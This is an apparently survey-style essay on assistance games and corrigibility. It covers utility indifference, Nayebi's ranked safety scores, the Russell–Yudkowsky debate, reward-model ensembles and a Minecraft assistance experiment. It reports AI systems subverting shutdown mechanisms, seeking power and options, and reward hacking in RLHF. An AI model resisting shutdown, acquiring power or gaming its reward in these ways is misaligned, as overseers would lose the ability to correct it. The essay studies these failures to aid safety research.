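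The remedy is to let her say that she cannot choose, and to represent her with several utility functions. The robot then treats one option as better than another only if all the functions agree. This corrects a mistake in the human model that averaging over complete utility functions could not fix. The specification is still just as fixed, though, because the designer has to say how her answers affect the set of functions and what the robot should do when the functions disagree. Spizzirri's reply from earlier, that the machine must eventually weight the functions, pick arbitrarily or ask, still applies in full.

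### Giving shutdown absolute priority

The same paper departs from ordinary utility theory in a different way to deal with shutdown. It starts from a result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Any robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and it will then try to get people to press the button or prevent them from pressing it, depending on which it prefers.

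Suppose the robot's utility is the value of its task plus a fixed value for being shut down. If the fixed value is high, the robot seeks shutdown even when nobody has asked for it, and if it is low, the robot avoids shutdown even when someone has. The value therefore has to depend on the human's order, so that shutting down is good if she ordered it and bad if she ordered the robot to continue. It also has to be large enough, because a penalty of 500 for evading an order will not stop a robot that can gain 1,000 by finishing its task, and designers do not know in advance how much a robot might think it can gain.

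The paper proposes making obedience infinitely more important than the task. The robot ranks options as a dictionary orders words, first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and then, only to break ties, by how well they accomplish the task. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, because no number of gains on the task can add up to one gain in obedience. The paper suggests that language models could give their operators' standing instructions the same priority over users' requests. It cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading models of the time sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was among the operators' instructions, where it should have carried the most weight.

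Absolute priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. If one plan has a one-in-a-billion chance that a shutdown order will fail and another has half that chance, the dictionary ordering selects the second plan even if it ruins the task. Almost any two plans differ slightly in this chance, so the task might never affect the robot's choice. Designers could tell the robot to ignore small differences, but they would then have to decide what counts as small.

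The ordering is a fixed specification, but it is much smaller than a prior over human preferences. People can also check whether a robot obeyed an order far more easily than whether it understood what they wanted.

### Utility indifference

Carey's hard-coded button, which worked even when the prior was wrong, is one of a family of designs in which the machine accepts shutdown regardless of what it infers about preferences. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) gives an early mathematical version. In its example, a person is ready to detonate explosives that will destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. The AI would normally try to take control of the explosives, so Armstrong changes its utility function so that it gains nothing by doing this.

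Let X be an event that decides whether the explosives go off, with X = 1 if they do. Group together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds where the explosives go off and U₀ the average where they do not. The new utility function v is the same as the old function u, except that in worlds where the explosives go off

v = u − U₁ + U₀

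The average of v in those worlds is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as in the other worlds. So before X happens, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 100 if it survives and 0 if it does not, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the explosives will go off. Disconnecting them lowers its utility by 1, so that option is worth 99 under both u and v. Leaving them alone is worth 10 under u and 100 under v, so the agent leaves them alone only under v.

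The designers do not need to understand u for this to work, which matters a great deal for the regress. If the machine's valuation comes from a bad prior, U₁ and U₀ will both be wrong, but the correction still removes the difference between them. Armstrong also describes a check that people could do with only a rough version of the machine's utility function. For any set of histories they can tell apart, the average value with an explosion should equal the average value without one.

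Several weaknesses remain. People could not sort all possible worlds into groups, so the machine would have to do it, which Armstrong calls potentially dangerous. If the machine became certain that the explosives would go off, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. A person's decision to press a button is less convenient because its probability depends on what the machine has done. The machine would also plan as though the explosion could not happen, so it would not prepare for one.

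Armstrong expects that a machine that rewrites itself would normally keep the correction, but describes ways this could fail. Another agent might threaten to destroy any AI that has the correction, or the machine might raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens. Indifference also gives the machine no positive reason to keep the off switch working, so, as Carey found, a small gain from dismantling the switch can defeat the scheme.

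The corrected function v is as fixed as u was, but the correction is one line of algebra that contains nothing about human values and would be the same for every machine.

### Ranked utilities

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that indifference is not enough, because it does not make a machine honest or ensure that the machines it builds will accept shutdown. His alternative splits the objective into five scores, in order of importance:

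- deference: +1 if the assistant waits for the human, and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off
- switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch will work
- truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise
- caution: a penalty for changing how well a range of other objectives could be met
- the task: its ordinary usefulness, which lies between −B and B.

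The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the scores. The weights are finite, but the gaps between them are large enough that, in the single-round game, no combination of gains on the lower-weighted scores can make up for a failure of deference. For example, let B be 10 and let the weights be 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without waiting loses 2 × 73 = 146 on deference. It can't gain anything on switch access, because waiting already gets the best possible score there. The most it could gain elsewhere is 2 × 42 = 84 on truthfulness, 41 on caution and 20 on the task, a total of 145, so the assistant waits.

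Nayebi proves that in the single-round off-switch game with private information, every optimal assistant waits for the human, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. This holds whatever each side knows and however unreliable the human is. The hotel robot with the wrong model of Alice would calculate, as before, that overriding her gains 2.4. But this gain would count only towards the lowest-ranked score, so the robot would ask her and obey.

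Always asking can reduce the payoff, as it did from 1.75 to 1 in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game. Nayebi's version lets the assistant send messages, which reduces this loss. If the assistant truthfully told the human which code it had, she could approve only the safe combinations, and the average payoff would be 2.

The guarantee covers the assistant's behaviour. To show that people also benefit, Nayebi adds two conditions from Carey and Everitt: the human orders shutdown whenever she should, and shutting down is safe. The assistant would still obey a careless human, but she might approve something harmful.

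Nayebi also proves that no reward function can meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. These environments contain a shutdown action worth 0, catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly rates above 0, and an action that permanently replaces all rewards with a very high constant. The last condition assumes that the machine counts rewards it has tampered with as genuine, but a machine that maximises a fixed valuation of histories need not do so. The catastrophic states are harder to dismiss, because any machine that rates a catastrophe above 0 will prefer it to being off.

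If the machine has to learn the five scores, it will inevitably make some errors. In the single-round game, the probability of a failure is at most Cε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned total, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, and assuming that any breach of caution lowers the caution score by at least 0.5, C is about 3. If both errors are 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the bound is about 15 per cent. Wider gaps would make C smaller, which would lower the bound provided that the errors did not grow with the weights.

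The bound depends on the largest error over all possible histories, which is hard to keep small because learned systems tend to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine learning one of collecting suitable data and generalising from it. That may be too optimistic, because a wrong prior or human model also leads to bad generalisation. But whether the assistant waited is much easier to learn than what Alice wants, so an error of a given size is less likely.

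Nayebi extends the guarantees to games with many rounds, in which assistants can create other assistants. He also considers assistants that an attacker has modified. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. But an efficient randomised check is possible over a limited number of steps.

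This design is openly a fixed specification. Nayebi hardcodes the five scores and their weights, and the caution score can include a penalty if the assistant changes them or gets a person to change them. This resembles the behaviour that critics fear, a machine protecting its own objective. However, the penalty compares the expected result of the assistant's action with what would have happened had it done nothing, so the assistant would also incur it by blocking an edit that people were about to make on their own initiative. The design still involves some inference, because the assistant uses its own model of the world to predict what would have happened.

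### Values that stay open to revision

Spizzirri would reject all these stopping points as permanent solutions for highly autonomous systems, though he accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor. His closure argument implies that even a well-chosen rule becomes dangerous once nothing can revise it. In one of his examples, designers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system might then learn to give clear explanations that do not match how it reached its conclusions. "Transparent" now has two meanings, and the original training cannot distinguish them because nobody needed the distinction at the time.

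Nayebi avoids this ambiguity in the truthfulness score by defining truth in advance as a match between a statement and the state of the world. This works only because the game has a fixed language in which every statement has a definite meaning. An assistant that talks to people in ordinary language would still face Spizzirri's problem.

Spizzirri's alternative, an open specification, has its own regress. A rule has to determine which interactions change the system's values and by how much. If designers fix this rule, they have written another specification that is much harder to check than a line of algebra or a list of five scores. If the rule can also change, the worry about manipulation returns.

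An open system might still escape the objection through the third premise if it acted on its current values without planning for how they might change. The off-switch theorem would then no longer cover it. Spizzirri acknowledges that whether anyone can build a capable open system is unsettled.

### Correction at every level

A robot in an assistance game lets people correct its beliefs about what they want, which a commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* calls object-level corrigibility. The commenter says people would also like to correct its prior, its human model, the way it updates, and anything else they find wrong. The commenter calls this "corrigibility at arbitrary meta-levels" and thinks nobody yet has the mathematical tools to express it. The commenter adds that uncertainty about values might turn out to be a step in the wrong direction if Bayesian reasoning itself is the obstacle.

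The reply agreed that a wrong human model is a severe problem, and said the errors could not be eliminated without fully simulating human minds. It favoured systems that tolerate such errors, perhaps by staying uncertain between several human models or by using methods that need no rule for how likely each human action is. Uncertainty between several models brings back the hierarchical prior, with its benefits and its fixed top level. Methods without such a rule would remove the human model from the first premise, but the reply did not describe one.

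Adding levels of uncertainty cannot meet the commenter's demand, because the levels collapse into one prior that people cannot correct from within. A machine that accepts shutdown and reprogramming comes closer to meeting it. People who can stop the machine and rewrite its code can change its prior, its model of humans and its method of updating all at once, even if the machine represents none of these as uncertain. Only its disposition to accept such changes has to hold regardless of what it believes, much as Tarsney's one principle does for people.

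Designers would still have to decide whether people should be able to change that disposition. If people can remove it, a mistaken or malicious operator can produce a machine that nobody can correct. If they cannot, the machine has one rule that nobody can correct, and its designers must correctly decide in advance what counts as an instruction and whose instructions count.

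## Arguments that preference uncertainty is still an improvement

Even if every design has to fix something in advance, a prior and a human model may be better things to fix than an ordinary goal, because they are easier to get right or do less harm when wrong. Russell and others have made both claims. Some of their arguments, if sound, would answer the objection by showing that a capable machine would not pursue a badly wrong objective. In other arguments, they concede that it might, and claim only that the danger is smaller or arrives later.

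### Writing a procedure instead of an answer

Russell made the best-known reply in his exchange with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander had written that the proposal only moved the problem up a level, since somebody must still write the rules for inferring preferences. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. He argued that someone who writes a square-root algorithm and proves it correct, instead of guessing the answer, has also moved the problem up a level but has solved it. He said the critics' reasoning would imply that computer science had never made any progress.

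A short, classic algorithm finds the square root of n by starting with a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with the average of x and n/x. For n = 10, a first guess of 3 leads in two steps to 3.16228, correct to five decimal places. A first guess of 100 takes eight steps to reach the same figure. The starting guess is a little like a weak prior, since a bad one slows the procedure but doesn't change the answer.

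Yudkowsky replied to this analogy by conceding that a learning rule is almost certainly simpler than human preferences, and he added that such a rule might even help a machine learn corrigibility. But the rule need not be as short as twenty lines of code, and he expected any version stated in English to be either too vague to mean anything or fatal. He also said the analogy had no bearing on shutdown, because a machine that learned the wrong utility function from people would still pursue it.

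Russell was discussing how hard it is to get the rule right, while Yudkowsky was discussing what happens if it is wrong. The square-root algorithm also illustrates Yudkowsky's point. If a programmer forgets the division and averages x with n, then for n = 10 the procedure settles on 10 from any starting guess, and running it longer only brings it closer to 10.

A programmer would notice this mistake immediately, because 10 × 10 is not 10. The proof that the correct algorithm works likewise relies on a condition, x² = n, that anyone can state without mentioning the algorithm. For a rule that learns preferences, the corresponding condition is that its output matches what people want, and nobody knows how to check this without already assuming a model of the human. Squaring also doesn't determine the sign of the root. If the first guess is negative, the algorithm converges on −3.16228, which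 passes the same test, and mathematicians exclude it by convention. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about a person's preferences and their exact opposite leaves designers with a similar choice of convention, but theirs matters far more.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell says he would like to prove that a machine built in a certain way will, with very high probability, behave almost as well for people as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could. He says researchers are a long way from proving this for very intelligent machines in the real world, and that a theorem with false axioms is about an imaginary world. Engineers also make a false assumption when they treat a steel beam as rigid, but they can trust the calculation if the forces they find would bend a real beam only slightly. Researchers have less reason to trust results based on models of people, because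 the known limits on how far an error can spread hold only under restrictive conditions.

The existing theorems are more modest. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Their assistant can't work out what other actions would have earned, but it sees the reward for what it and the human did, and can use that to check its choices. Outside the game, a machine would have to infer the reward from a rating, a complaint or a smile, and would need a model of human behavior to interpret any of these.

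Russell's analogy is therefore a good reason to look for a learning rule rather than a list of human values. The analogy would also answer the objection if there were a proof of the kind he describes, because W would then be close enough to what people want. Without that proof, designers have less to write but no independent way to check what they have written.

### Errors that evidence can correct

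Russell also told Alexander that the machine should start from a weak prior and gradually converge. It should then correct its early mistakes, whereas a machine with a fixed objective has no reason to act on evidence that the objective is wrong.

Suppose an assistant can book Alice a large hotel on each of 100 trips. Alice dislikes large hotels, so each booking is worth −10 to her, but the assistant's designer believes she likes them and that each is worth 10. An assistant with the designer's belief as its fixed objective books every time, for a total of −1,000. A second assistant gives the designer's belief a probability of 99 per cent and its opposite 1 per cent. It correctly expects Alice to complain after 80 per cent of stays if she dislikes large hotels and 20 per cent if she likes them. Each complaint therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes them by four, and each stay without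 a complaint divides those odds by four. The assistant stops booking once there have been four more stays with complaints than without, which takes about seven trips on average, so Alice loses about 70 instead of 1,000.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the standard model, because Alice's complaints would also reach the designer, who could rewrite the fixed objective, as people routinely do with ordinary software. The uncertain assistant's advantage is that it corrects itself without a rewrite, which matters most if the machine is capable enough to prevent one.

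The advantage disappears if the assistant's model of the human is wrong. If the assistant believes that Alice complains about every hotel equally often, the odds stay at 99 to 1 however much she complains. If it believes that she complains mainly about hotels she likes, in the hope of a discount, her complaints make it more confident in its mistake.

To protect the prior, *Human Compatible* proposes that the machine start with fairly simple hypotheses about preferences and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the data badly, perhaps ending with the universal prior. Rohin Shah thinks this could work in principle, but doubts that it is computationally feasible and does not see how it would handle changing preferences. The method also adds hypotheses only when predictions fail, so a wrong model of humans that predicts their behaviour well would never lead the machine to add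 any.

Shah's own work suggests that evidence about preferences is plentiful. On the podcast TalkRL, he asked listeners to imagine a robot that knows physics but has never encountered people. It arrives on Earth and finds vases standing unbroken on tables, although they are easy to knock over and almost impossible to repair. Before watching anyone act, it can infer that somebody wants the vases intact. From the trucks and cargo ships that carry food, it can infer that people care about eating.

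However, Shah also gives an example where the same method leads to a conclusion people might not want a machine to adopt. Western governments spend little of their budgets on feeding people in other countries, so a robot that assumes noisy rationality may infer that their citizens care only slightly about hunger abroad. Shah calls this in some sense accurate, judging by what countries do rather than what they say. The robot has to determine whether the low spending reflects a preference or a failing.

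Shah doubts that a machine's model of humans has to be very accurate to avoid the worst outcomes. He points out that there is so much evidence that people mind being murdered that only a strange model would conclude otherwise. One reply was that the danger is greater if the machine learns only from what people do to reach their goals. Hardly anyone works to bring about a utopia or prevent an exotic disaster, so ordinary behaviour reveals little about how people rank such futures. Shah answered that a realistic machine would also learn from what people say, so they could simply tell it what they prefer. This makes a moderately wrong model less alarming, provided that the machine treats plain statements as strong evidence.

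This defence partly answers the objection by showing that W can be right even when the designer's best guess was wrong, as long as the truth had some probability and the evidence points towards it. If either condition fails, the machine loses this advantage over one with a fixed objective.

### Acting while still learning

Preference uncertainty might also be useful before a machine converges. Alexander, who is otherwise sympathetic to the critics, gives the example of a babysitting robot programmed to take children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go, but it is still programmed to go. A robot that was trying to learn what she wanted would treat the barricade as strong evidence that it should stay. He thinks assistance games could be useful for machines like this one, whose ability is below human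 level.

A robot could also learn preferences first and act on them afterwards. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on early alignment research, describes a naive plan to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train a machine to maximise it. Assistance games were partly a response to this plan's problems.

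*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Shah, Russell and others, compares the two approaches. In reward learning, one module estimates what people want and passes the estimate, which may be a probability distribution, to a second module that acts on it. An assistant combines the two modules, so it can plan around what it expects to learn. On the TalkRL podcast, Shah explained the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but she is at the office and the robot can't reach her. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistant can make it, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie.

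Suppose the right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 1, and an hour's delay subtracts 3. The crust takes an hour to make, and the three fillings are equally likely.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake now | (10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then add the filling | 10 |

A system that must finish learning before it acts can follow only the first two plans.

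Shah describes two other benefits. First, an assistant asks only questions that are likely to matter. A household robot that had to learn Alice's entire reward function before starting work might ask when she eats dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. An assistant can leave the last question until aliens look likely. Second, an assistant can learn and help during the same task. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward learner would watch her make the whole pie and help next time.

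The paper also proves that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance in which all communication happens before any action. An ideal assistant can always do at least as well as an ideal reward learner, because it can choose to ask everything first. Shah stresses that the paper is about ideal agents and does not explain how to build them.

Separating the modules lets people inspect what the first has learned before the second acts, an advantage this comparison leaves out. One commenter asked Vendrov why anyone would put a prior into a superintelligent machine instead of updating the prior first and examining the result. Vendrov agreed that this should be done as far as possible, but thought the machine should keep any remaining uncertainty, since designers were unlikely to remove it all.

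In the argument from fully updated deference, a machine is dangerous because it can plan around future learning, as the pie robot does. The robot makes the crust because it expects to know more later, and a machine that avoids shutdown so that it can learn and then act is reasoning in the same way. Reward learning doesn't remove this danger. Its second module can no longer learn about preferences, so it is in effect fully updated from its first day and learns no more from a person reaching for the off switch than from the lightning in the off-switch game.

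Keeping options open raises a related difficulty. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies "delayed specification" games, in which the agent will learn the true reward function at some later time and can learn nothing about it before then. If the rewards before that time are small enough to ignore, the agent should try to be in a state s with the highest value of

Σ P(θ) × V*(s; θ)

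where V*(s; θ) is the most reward it could obtain from s onwards if it knew θ. An agent that maximises this sum has a reason not to break vases, because somebody may turn out to want them. But money, computing power and freedom from interference would help it under almost any θ, so it has a reason to acquire them too. The options it preserves are its own, and people may have fewer as a result. In these games the human's actions do not affect what happens next, so there is no off switch for the agent to worry about. If there were one, staying switched on would be among the most valuable options.

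An assistant can also help badly because it misunderstands how a person learns. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) points out that methods which assume people already act on their preferences, with some noise, can fail when people are still finding out what they like by trying things. Suppose Alice moves to a new town and tries a different café each day. A robot that treats each visit as a considered choice may start reserving tables at the first two, and she may never discover that she would have liked the fifth best.

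Careful behaviour during learning is a real improvement over the coffee robot, which would have no reason to ask anything. But it is an improvement in degree, and it does not show that the machine's final valuation will be right or that people will be able to change it.

### Whether the science can keep pace

Paul Christiano reports another defence from a discussion with Russell. As he understands it, Russell accepts that inferring people's goals may be hard even with unlimited data and computing power. But cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that designers always have a model of people that is good enough for the machines of the time. People would then be content to let those machines act on the best current guess about human values. Vendrov agrees that a good enough solution would be valuable, because it would let people use more capable AI safely and allow more time for alignment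 research, some of which AI could do.

*Human Compatible* argues that we can expect progress because companies can make a lot of money from machines that learn preferences well. Shah, for example, says he would pay a lot for an assistant that learned when he likes to have meetings and scheduled them without help. However, a simple model of the human already works fairly well for narrow tasks like this. The market may do less to improve the models that a machine would need to run a company or plan a city.

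The defence depends on whether the human model improves fast enough to keep up with more capable machines, which optimise harder and so leave people able to tolerate only smaller errors in it. Suppose the tolerable error is now ten times the actual error, and that cognitive science reduces the actual error by 10 per cent a year while the tolerable error falls by 20 per cent. The margin would be gone in about 20 years. If the actual error also fell by 20 per cent a year, the margin would last indefinitely. These rates are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. Christiano finds the defence mostly plausible if preference uncertainty only has to serve for a brief period, or if AI systems do most of the cognitive science themselves.

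Christiano is less enthusiastic about preference uncertainty for a different reason. It helps most when a machine would otherwise do harm because it did not understand what people wanted. He thinks a capable machine is very unlikely to kill everyone through such a misunderstanding, because people would so obviously object. If one did kill everyone, the more likely explanation would be that its training had given it some other goal, and a better model of humans would not help.

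Machines that are already running would also have to accept each new human model, and a machine that maximises W has a reason to resist. The stopgap defence therefore needs machines too weak to resist, or a source of corrigibility other than uncertainty. With either, it could work for as long as the margin lasts, but it only postpones the objection.

### Stating the problem correctly

An assistance game may be a valuable statement of the problem even if it does not solve it. Christiano notes that a machine could do well in one without explicitly representing its uncertainty, so a critic might object that the game only restates the problem and should be compared with other statements of it, not with other solutions. Christiano's critic might still accept the game as a reasonable way to explain the problem to AI researchers without talking about robots killing people. Vendrov says he has found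 a precise mathematical object very helpful in such conversations, compared with scattered blog posts that define "alignment" and "corrigibility". Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want" and says they do not explain how to build a safe machine.

On AXRP (2021), a podcast about the risks of AI, the host Daniel Filan suggested that assistance games provide a method of analysis that leads designers to notice, before they switch a machine on, how hard it is to specify its goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was first author on the original paper, agreed and compared assistance games with supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples. He described supervised learning as a language for specifying goals that works well when the goal is to label images. People can't write down what makes a picture a picture of a cat, but they can supply thousands of examples. On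 this view, researchers should study how people communicate a goal as carefully as they study how a machine pursues one.

A good problem statement should let people find out when a proposed solution fails, and assistance games do this well. Carey's counterexamples and the file-deletion games are both written in the framework they criticise, and so is the objection, since the formula for W comes from the definition of the game. Critics can point to the prior or the human model in an assistance game and calculate the damage, whereas with the standard model they could only tell stories about what a designer might have left out.

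It is less clear whether the game poses the right problem. It assumes that the human has a fixed θ and knows it. Chan and colleagues drop the second assumption, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ vary between rounds, so researchers can relax parts of the framework without abandoning it. People's wish to keep control of a machine that may be badly designed is harder to fit in. Vendrov thinks corrigibility doesn't fit cleanly into the framework, so he prefers to point its supporters to the difficulties with human models. He is not sure whether uncertainty about utility is conceptual progress or "a wrong-way reduction of a hard problem into an impossible problem".

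The statement also has to connect with the way engineers build AI. Russell reminded Alexander that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use old-fashioned search as well as neural networks. Yudkowsky accepted that people can train powerful systems to pursue clearly defined goals in an artificial world whose rules the programmers know. But he said they can't tell such a system to make actual paperclips. They can write a function that scores the image from a webcam, and the system will try to produce images that score well, whether or not there are paperclips in front of the camera. Preferences present a similar problem, because a system can observe people's behaviour but not the preferences behind it.

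Shah has a related reason for not working on assistance-game algorithms himself. They need explicit probabilities over a vast space of reward functions, and he expects very capable AI to arrive before good techniques for this. Deep learning searches for a program that behaves well on the training data, and only some of the programs that do would reason like an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained an assistant on a large assistance game in Minecraft, which weakens the objection that nobody can do this at all, but the designers could specify every possible goal in that game as a blueprint.

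On this defence, preference uncertainty is an improvement because researchers can now see where the fixed-objective problem lies and measure some of it, even if preference uncertainty does not escape the problem.

### Russell's position in October 2026

Russell called perfect alignment unattainable when commenting on the model that OpenAI scrapped, which suggests that he does not expect a complete escape from the fixed-objective problem either. The Information quoted him as saying of OpenAI's decision, "I think it's about time". According to InternetUA, he said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He also rejected the idea that alignment is something engineers do once before leaving the system to run by itself. In his view, the aim is for AI systems to act in ways that ultimately benefit people, which is extremely difficult to turn into a precise mathematical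 objective.

This fits the defences that promise only an improvement. A machine that never knows exactly what people want has reason to keep asking, and a science of human behaviour that has to keep pace with AI is ongoing rather than one-off. In the square-root analogy, no computer writes out the square root of 10 exactly, but programmers can prove how close the answer is. Russell could likewise say that a machine needs only a good approximation of human preferences, as he did when he discussed a utility function that was 0.1 per cent wrong, but he would still need to prove how close the approximation is.

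Russell's remarks also concede a point to the critics, because if perfect alignment is unattainable, a machine that has learned everything it can will still be wrong about something, and people may need to stop it. He does not rely on the machine's own uncertainty to let them do so. He criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow the development of AI and called instead for compulsory state certification of models before they go on sale. He compared the models with airliners, which may not carry passengers without lengthy tests and a certificate.

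An airliner's wings, however, stay the same after certification, whereas a machine that keeps learning from people may behave quite differently a year after its tests, depending on what they have said and done since. To certify such a machine, inspectors would have to examine how it learns, including its prior and its model of humans, as well as how it behaves.

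## Evidence from systems that represent uncertainty about rewards

Most of the arguments so far concern ideal machines or small worked examples. Researchers have also built systems that keep track of what people might want, and have measured how much this helps.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues developed an algorithm called AssistanceZero for a Minecraft assistance game, the largest assistance game that anyone has tested with real people. It has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier experiments had fewer than 20. The person and the assistant move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, placing and breaking blocks to build a structure from a blueprint that only the person can see. The pair earns one point for each action that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and loses one for each action that takes it further away.

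Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so it could place the blocks itself.

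AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by simulating many sequences of moves. To simulate a move in Minecraft, the assistant needs to predict what the person will do next and how many points the move will earn, and both depend on the hidden blueprint. A neural network therefore predicts the person's next action and estimates the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house. If the network gives stone a probability of 70 per cent at an empty location, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. Below 50 per cent, the average is negative, so the assistant does better to wait.

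These probabilities are an approximate posterior. The network learned the prior by training on some of the houses in the game's dataset, rather than being given a formula for it. It was tested on other houses.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight candidate human models. Two were reinforcement learning agents trained only to finish the house, one of which approximated the Boltzmann model. Three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning. The table gives the best of each kind of imitator, with prediction error on a logarithmic scale.

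| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with the first two models did worst, which the researchers attribute to treating people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. This is direct evidence that the usual human model can make an assistant worse even when the prior is good. The game has no off switch for the assistant to disable, so the only harm was less useful help with a house.

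When the combined model stood in for the person, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to predict what people would build, much as a code-completion tool predicts what they would type, built 2 per cent. Further training to imitate an expert assistant raised this to 3 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to the game.

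Sixteen participants then each built the same house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often broke the rest. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that, in theory, the human can work out the robot's beliefs after every move. The participants knew nothing about how their assistants worked, but their corrections still succeeded.

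The experiment shows that a machine can learn to play a large assistance game well, but the conditions were favourable. The designers could list every possible goal, score every action exactly, and draw the training and test houses from the same source.

### Replacing blueprints with conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots. The actions would be messages, and each θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the user, because the judge would know the real task.

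The simulated user in this plan is a model of a human, and it might be a poor one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that prompting an assistant model to act as a user works badly, and that models trained on what real users write do better. Assistants also performed worse with the more realistic simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the user as part of the assistant's environment, so an assistant trained with a simulator trains in a different environment from the one it will work in.

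*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines an assistance game for conversations and deliberately gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it talks to. This is a harder test than one in which the model is exactly right, although both the modeled user and the simulated user are artificial.

### One reward model or several

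By contrast, companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which produces a single estimate of what people want and no record of how uncertain that estimate is. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes how designers fit a reward model that scores each answer, assuming that people choose between two answers according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. They pick the model that makes the recorded comparisons most probable, then train the chatbot to score highly without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

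The chatbot may then find answers that score highly for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. One defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained from different random starting points. Suppose five models give an off-topic answer scores of 3, 0, −1, −1 and −1. Using the first model alone would reward the answer, but the average score is 0 and the median is −1. Disagreement between the models is also a sign that the score is uncertain, and designers can subtract a penalty based on how much the models disagree.

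Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size. The models were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data, but they gave different scores to the answers a chatbot produced when it optimised for one of them. Scores differed more between models that were pretrained separately than between models that shared a pretrained network and differed only in the final stage of training.

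Ensembles of reward models selected better summaries than a single model did. In one test, the researchers generated several summaries of a text and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model preferred this summary to the original system's 85.3 per cent of the time when a single model did the scoring, 87.3 per cent when an ensemble with a shared pretrained network did, and 90 per cent when the ensemble's members were entirely separate.

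Ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, however, because their models shared some errors. In the comparison data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the ensemble scored quality, and left out numbers when it scored factual accuracy. If all five models give a bad answer a score of 2, the average and median are both 2 and there is no disagreement to penalise. An ensemble has the same weakness as a prior that excludes the truth, because its uncertainty covers only the possibilities its members represent.

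Earlier work had suggested that disagreement predicted error poorly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes, partly because all its members came from the same language model. Choosing new comparisons where the ensemble was most uncertain worked no better than choosing them at random.

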